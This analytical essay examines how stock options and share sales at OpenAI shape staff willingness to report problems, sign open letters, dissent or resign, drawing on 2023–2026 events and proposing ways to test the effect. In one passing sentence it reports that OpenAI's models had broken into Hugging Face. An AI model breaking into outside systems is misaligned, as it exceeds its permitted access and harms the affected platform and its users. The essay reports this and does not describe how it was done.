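*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that people whose pay includes stock should be readier to report fraud, because shareholders gain in the long run if someone stops it before it grows. It contrasts this with Call and colleagues' finding that options seem to have the opposite effect. One reason for the difference could be how soon employees expect to sell.

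Suppose management is hiding a fault in a product. If the directors act now, the share price will fall by 20 per cent. If they do nothing, the fault is equally likely to stay hidden and do no harm or to emerge in two years and cut the price by 60 per cent. On average, waiting costs shareholders 30 per cent.

The engineer with $22 million in equity would lose $4.4 million if the board acted now and an average of $6.6 million if it waited. If she intends to keep her shares, she should want the board to act now. But if a tender offer is due in six months and she plans to sell all $18 million of her vested shares in it, waiting would leave only her $4 million in unvested equity at risk, and she would lose an average of $1.2 million. She would then be $3.2 million better off if nobody disclosed the fault until the sale had closed. If she knew about the fault, selling without disclosing it could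 be fraud. An employee who had only heard worrying rumours might sell without asking about them.

The recent hire would lose $800,000 if the board acted and an average of $1.2 million if it waited, and the two-year rule would probably stop her from selling in time. Only employees who expect to sell soon have a reason to hope that the bad news comes later.

Even long-term shareholders might not realise that the board had helped them, because they would see a 20 per cent fall on the day the directors acted but not the larger loss the directors had prevented. Executives could truthfully say that the price had been higher before the board interfered. The directors would need to explain quickly what management had done, with enough evidence to persuade people whose savings were shrinking. In 2023, the board gave its staff almost no explanation.

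Persuading them would be harder still if the board's decision helped the public at the company's expense. If the Safety and Security Committee delayed a flagship model to protect the public and the share price permanently fell by 10 per cent, the engineer who had kept most of her shares would lose $2.2 million, while the one who had sold most of hers would lose $400,000.

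## What OpenAI staff have done since 2024

OpenAI's employees have not yet had to choose between supporting a costly safety decision and protecting the price of their shares. No dispute between the board and management has become public since November 2023. Since then, staff have sold more than $16 billion of equity, and some have signed public letters, gone to court or resigned. OpenAI has also dismissed three safety researchers who say they were doing their jobs.

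If cash makes employees freer to disagree with management, open disagreement should have grown after the large share sales, mostly among people with the two years' service needed to take part. If the shares they kept make them want to protect the share price, they should have avoided anything that might lower it. The table includes the 2023 letter for comparison.

| Date | What they did | OpenAI participants | Management's position | What they risked |
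|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Demanded Altman's return | About 730 of 770 staff | Senior executives signed | Little, if the board gave way |
| April 2025 | Filed a court brief against the restructuring | 12 former employees | Opposed | Gains on any units they still held |
| February 2026 | Signed a letter on military uses of AI | 93 of roughly 4,000 staff | Accepted the limits, then made its own Pentagon deal | Management's displeasure |
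| July 2026 | Signed "Pacing the Frontier" | 330 of roughly 4,000 staff, and 394 by October | Endorsed it | Almost nothing |
| October 2026 | Wrote to the safety committee after their dismissal | 3 former employees | Disputed their account | They had already lost their jobs |

The figure of 4,000 dates from the end of 2025. If OpenAI has kept growing, a slightly smaller fraction of staff signed the 2026 letters than the table implies.

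### The 2025 court brief

On 11 April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). OpenAI was then planning a restructuring that might have ended the nonprofit's control. The former employees wrote in their filing that ending this control "would fundamentally violate its mission" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*). One of the twelve, Todor Markov, also criticised Altman over the old exit agreements (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*).

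The twelve had no OpenAI jobs or unvested grants to lose. But any who still held profit participation units were opposing a change that would probably make them richer, because ordinary shares would have no tenfold cap. The number who held units is not public. OpenAI also still decided who could take part in share sales, and their only protection was its 2024 promises not to punish critics.

Less than two weeks after the twelve made their request, a group that included former employees published an open letter against the restructuring and sent it to the nonprofit's directors, Fortune reported. The judge later rejected the brief, finding that it made factual claims but didn't help with the legal questions. In the end, the nonprofit kept its right to appoint the company's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated those terms, so they probably deserve more of the credit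 than the former employees.

### Two letters, five months apart

In February 2026 Anthropic was refusing to let the US Department of Defense use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to refuse the same demands. More than 200 had signed by 27 February (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026)). By the next day, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees had signed, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026).

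OpenAI employees who signed the letter were asking the company to risk a similar threat from the government, which could have hurt the share price. But Altman told staff in a memo that same Friday that OpenAI would draw the same lines as Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Employees who signed after reading the memo were therefore agreeing with their chief executive.

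The disagreement sharpened after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. An OpenAI alignment researcher and a research scientist publicly criticised the deal, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Some OpenAI employees also signed a court filing in support of Anthropic in a personal capacity, and the joint letter reached nearly 900 signatures across Google and OpenAI (Fortune (2026)). If OpenAI's share of the signatures stayed the same, about 125 of its staff signed the letter.

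The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter did not ask any company to slow down now. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) as *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 signers that day, including 330 from OpenAI.

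OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours. It had little reason not to, since Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had called in June for an international body that could slow AI development (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the statement, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Pachocki, the chief research officer and the head of safety all signed it (Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

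Roughly three times as many OpenAI employees signed the July letter as the February one. OpenAI held no large share sale between the two, so staff had about the same access to cash both times. The obvious differences are that management supported the July letter from the start and that its request was aimed at Washington. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which alarmed many people in the industry.

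The share of signers who stayed anonymous roughly indicates how risky signing felt. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the "right to warn" letter in June 2024 withheld their names. About half the signers withheld theirs in February 2026, and 24 per cent did in July. The last two figures cover every company involved, so they may reflect Google and Anthropic more than OpenAI. Still, people seem to have felt safer as their employers' positions moved closer to their own.

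None of this shows whether richer employees were more likely to sign. Researchers could test this easily by checking when the named signers joined, a date many people publish. Staff who had joined by October 2023 could sell shares in October 2025, and most later recruits could not. If cash from those sales encouraged people to sign, the longer-serving group should be overrepresented among the named February signers. Seniority would complicate the result, because well-established employees may speak more freely for reasons other than money.

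### Disagreement that cost people their jobs

Employees have also won an argument with management. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe how staff made Greg Brockman give way. They prevailed even though his influence had been growing, according to *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (24matins, 2026).

The day before Lovely's article appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was conducting an independent review.

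OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) collects their different accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The company replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

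OpenAI has not published enough detail for an outsider to decide who is right. More than one explanation could be true, because a company may enforce a rule against an inconvenient employee but not against others.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They also credited Wang with coining the term "pacing", which gave the July statement its name. Management had endorsed that statement about two months before it dismissed Wang.

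Under the cash argument, these three would not have been likely dissenters. Wang had returned to OpenAI in 2025, and the other two seem to have joined at around the same time. If so, the two-year rule would have kept all of them out of the share sales. They would also normally have forfeited most of their grants on dismissal. But they wrote that they had followed the company's working norms at the time, so they may not have realised they were risking anything. Their case is therefore weak evidence about who will knowingly accept a loss.

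It may be more informative about the people still there. Suppose an engineer with $4 million in unvested equity believes that contacting an outside safety group adds a 2 per cent chance of dismissal. Contacting the group would then cost her an expected $80,000 in equity, plus the expected loss of salary. If she doesn't know which contacts are allowed, she might think the chance of dismissal is much higher.

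California law gives limited protection to employees who report concerns. Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the research group LawAI, said the state generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Nolan (2026) quoted him in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* and concluded that the three fired employees probably would not qualify. A report to the Group's own directors would seem to count as internal. It is less clear whether a report to the Foundation's safety committee would, because the Foundation is a separate organisation.

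Leopold Aschenbrenner's experience suggests that even going to the directors can be risky. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarised, OpenAI's HR department gave him an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board. He also says that before dismissing him in 2024, the company questioned him about the superalignment team's "loyalty" and his own activity during the 2023 board dispute. If this is accurate, management cared which employees had sided with the directors, and colleagues who heard about it would hesitate to do the same.

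### The departures around the August buyback

Several senior staff left OpenAI in 2026, around the time the company bought $7 billion of employees' shares. *Greg Brockman Brushes Off OpenAI Leadership Changes Amid Shake-Up* (Hunt, 2026) covers both together, but the timing alone does not show that executives left because they had sold shares.

The dates don't fit that explanation well. At least eleven executives and project leaders left between April and mid-July, before the buyback, according to 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026). They could have known about the buyback, because OpenAI had planned it since March. But former employees could sell too, so anyone who wanted to leave had little reason to time a resignation around the sale.

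Several of the best-known leavers had also joined too recently to sell under the two-year rule:

| Executive | Joined | Left | Reported circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo, head of applications | 2025 | July 2026 | Illness; stayed on as a part-time adviser |
| Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | December 2025 | August 2026 | Brockman told her that her time was ending |
| Chris Malone, head of data centres | March 2026 | August 2026 | His reporting line had changed in a reorganisation |
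| Brad Lightcap, former chief operating officer | Well before 2023 | August 2026 | Had moved to "special projects" in April |

Only Lightcap had clearly served long enough. He had lost his main job four months earlier, which is enough to explain his exit without the buyback.

Dresser's case shows how easily an outsider can misread a resignation. *OpenAI人才流失潮在IPO前夕敲响“重大警钟”* (乐天, 2026) reported that Kevin McCormick, the founder of an AI start-up, said she had probably given up a rich pay package by leaving within a year. If her grant vested evenly over four years, she would have kept only about a sixth of it. But The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reported that Brockman had called to tell her she was on her way out. If she had no choice, the equity she forfeited is not evidence that she was willing to give it up.

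Brockman told CNBC that the departures were not especially unusual and drew more scrutiny than other companies' because of the attention OpenAI gets (정 (2026), in *IPO 앞둔 오픈AI, 핵심 인력 잇단 이탈…데이터센터 총괄도 떠나*). He has a point, because a dozen departures mean little unless we know how many senior people OpenAI has and how many leave in a normal year. But he also had a strong reason to play them down before a stock market listing. 龙, in *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, summarised a Financial Times report that staff were tired of reorganisations after nearly five that year. Executives had repeatedly moved into new or vaguely defined jobs before leaving. This reshuffling accounts for more of the departures than the share sale does.

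Rival employers explain some of the others. Three leaders of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project went to Meta.

The safety researchers who left in 2024 are another reason to doubt that cash drives departures. Fortune (2024) named eight who had left by that August, including the co-founder John Schulman, after Sutskever and Leike resigned in May. All of them left before the three largest sales, although some may have sold units in earlier ones.

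### Leaving and speaking

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

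Robinson had worked at OpenAI long enough to sell shares in both October 2025 and August 2026. If his first grant vested evenly over four years, he had earned seven-eighths of it, so he had little left to forfeit apart from any later grants. He therefore fits the cash argument better than anyone else who left that year. It is not publicly known whether he sold any shares, and the reasons he gave for leaving concern safety.

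Under the exit terms that OpenAI dropped in 2024, a former employee could have lost all of their vested equity for publishing an essay like his. Robinson, Andrew Ho and the three dismissed researchers all publicly criticised the company or the industry soon after they left. Former employees now seem to risk much less by speaking critically, while current employees could still lose their jobs and unvested grants. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned before the change, is still the clearest example of someone who estimated how much he might lose by speaking and left anyway.

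On 8 October, the day the three researchers published their letter, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged others to follow those who had left, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Leaving would be expensive for anyone who moved to a university or charity. If unvested equity averages about $3 million per employee, the 394 OpenAI staff who signed the July statement would together forfeit nearly $1.2 billion by leaving. Those who had already sold shares could follow his advice most easily, and Hirschman thought easy exit could weaken voice in this way.

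Paul Christiano had made the opposite choice a month earlier by joining the Foundation's board. He said the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the challenge (CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026)). To help it do so, he needs employees who will tell him what is happening inside the company and carry out unpopular decisions, so his job becomes harder if Bengio persuades many of them to leave. But staying may achieve very little if management ignores or fires employees who raise concerns.

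### How to tell whether share sales affect departures

OpenAI does not publish its staff turnover, so outsiders cannot compare turnover before and after a share sale. A sale could raise or lower it. The cash makes it easier for staff to afford to leave, but a sale also removes one reason to join a listed rival, whose shares are easier to sell. Wilson's article describes tender offers as "just a release valve for liquidity", which suggests that they relieve pressure on staff to go elsewhere.

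Comparing employees who sold shares with those who didn't would be misleading, because the two groups probably differed before the sale. The two-year rule allows a better comparison. Someone who joined OpenAI in September 2023 could sell shares in October 2025, while a colleague who joined that November had to wait, probably until August 2026. The two had nearly the same experience and had vested nearly the same fraction of their first grants. If cash makes people leave, the September recruits should have resigned more often during those ten months. OpenAI could check this in its personnel records and also compare how often each group signed the February letter.

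The groups would be small, because OpenAI's workforce grew by about 100 people a month in the year after November 2023. With 300 people in each group, a rise in departures from 10 to 15 per cent would be hard to distinguish from chance. The dividing date is also close to the November 2023 dispute, which complicates the comparison because people who joined before the dispute had lived through the staff revolt, while those who joined afterwards had chosen OpenAI knowing about it.

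Anthropic, which has more than 5,000 employees, may provide a larger test. On the day it listed, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* what sudden wealth would do to its staff. The dates on which employees may sell are public, so a cluster of departures after those dates would suggest that being able to sell influenced their decision to leave. Any effect may take years to appear, because most of their shares are still locked up and the inventors Bernstein studied left over five years.
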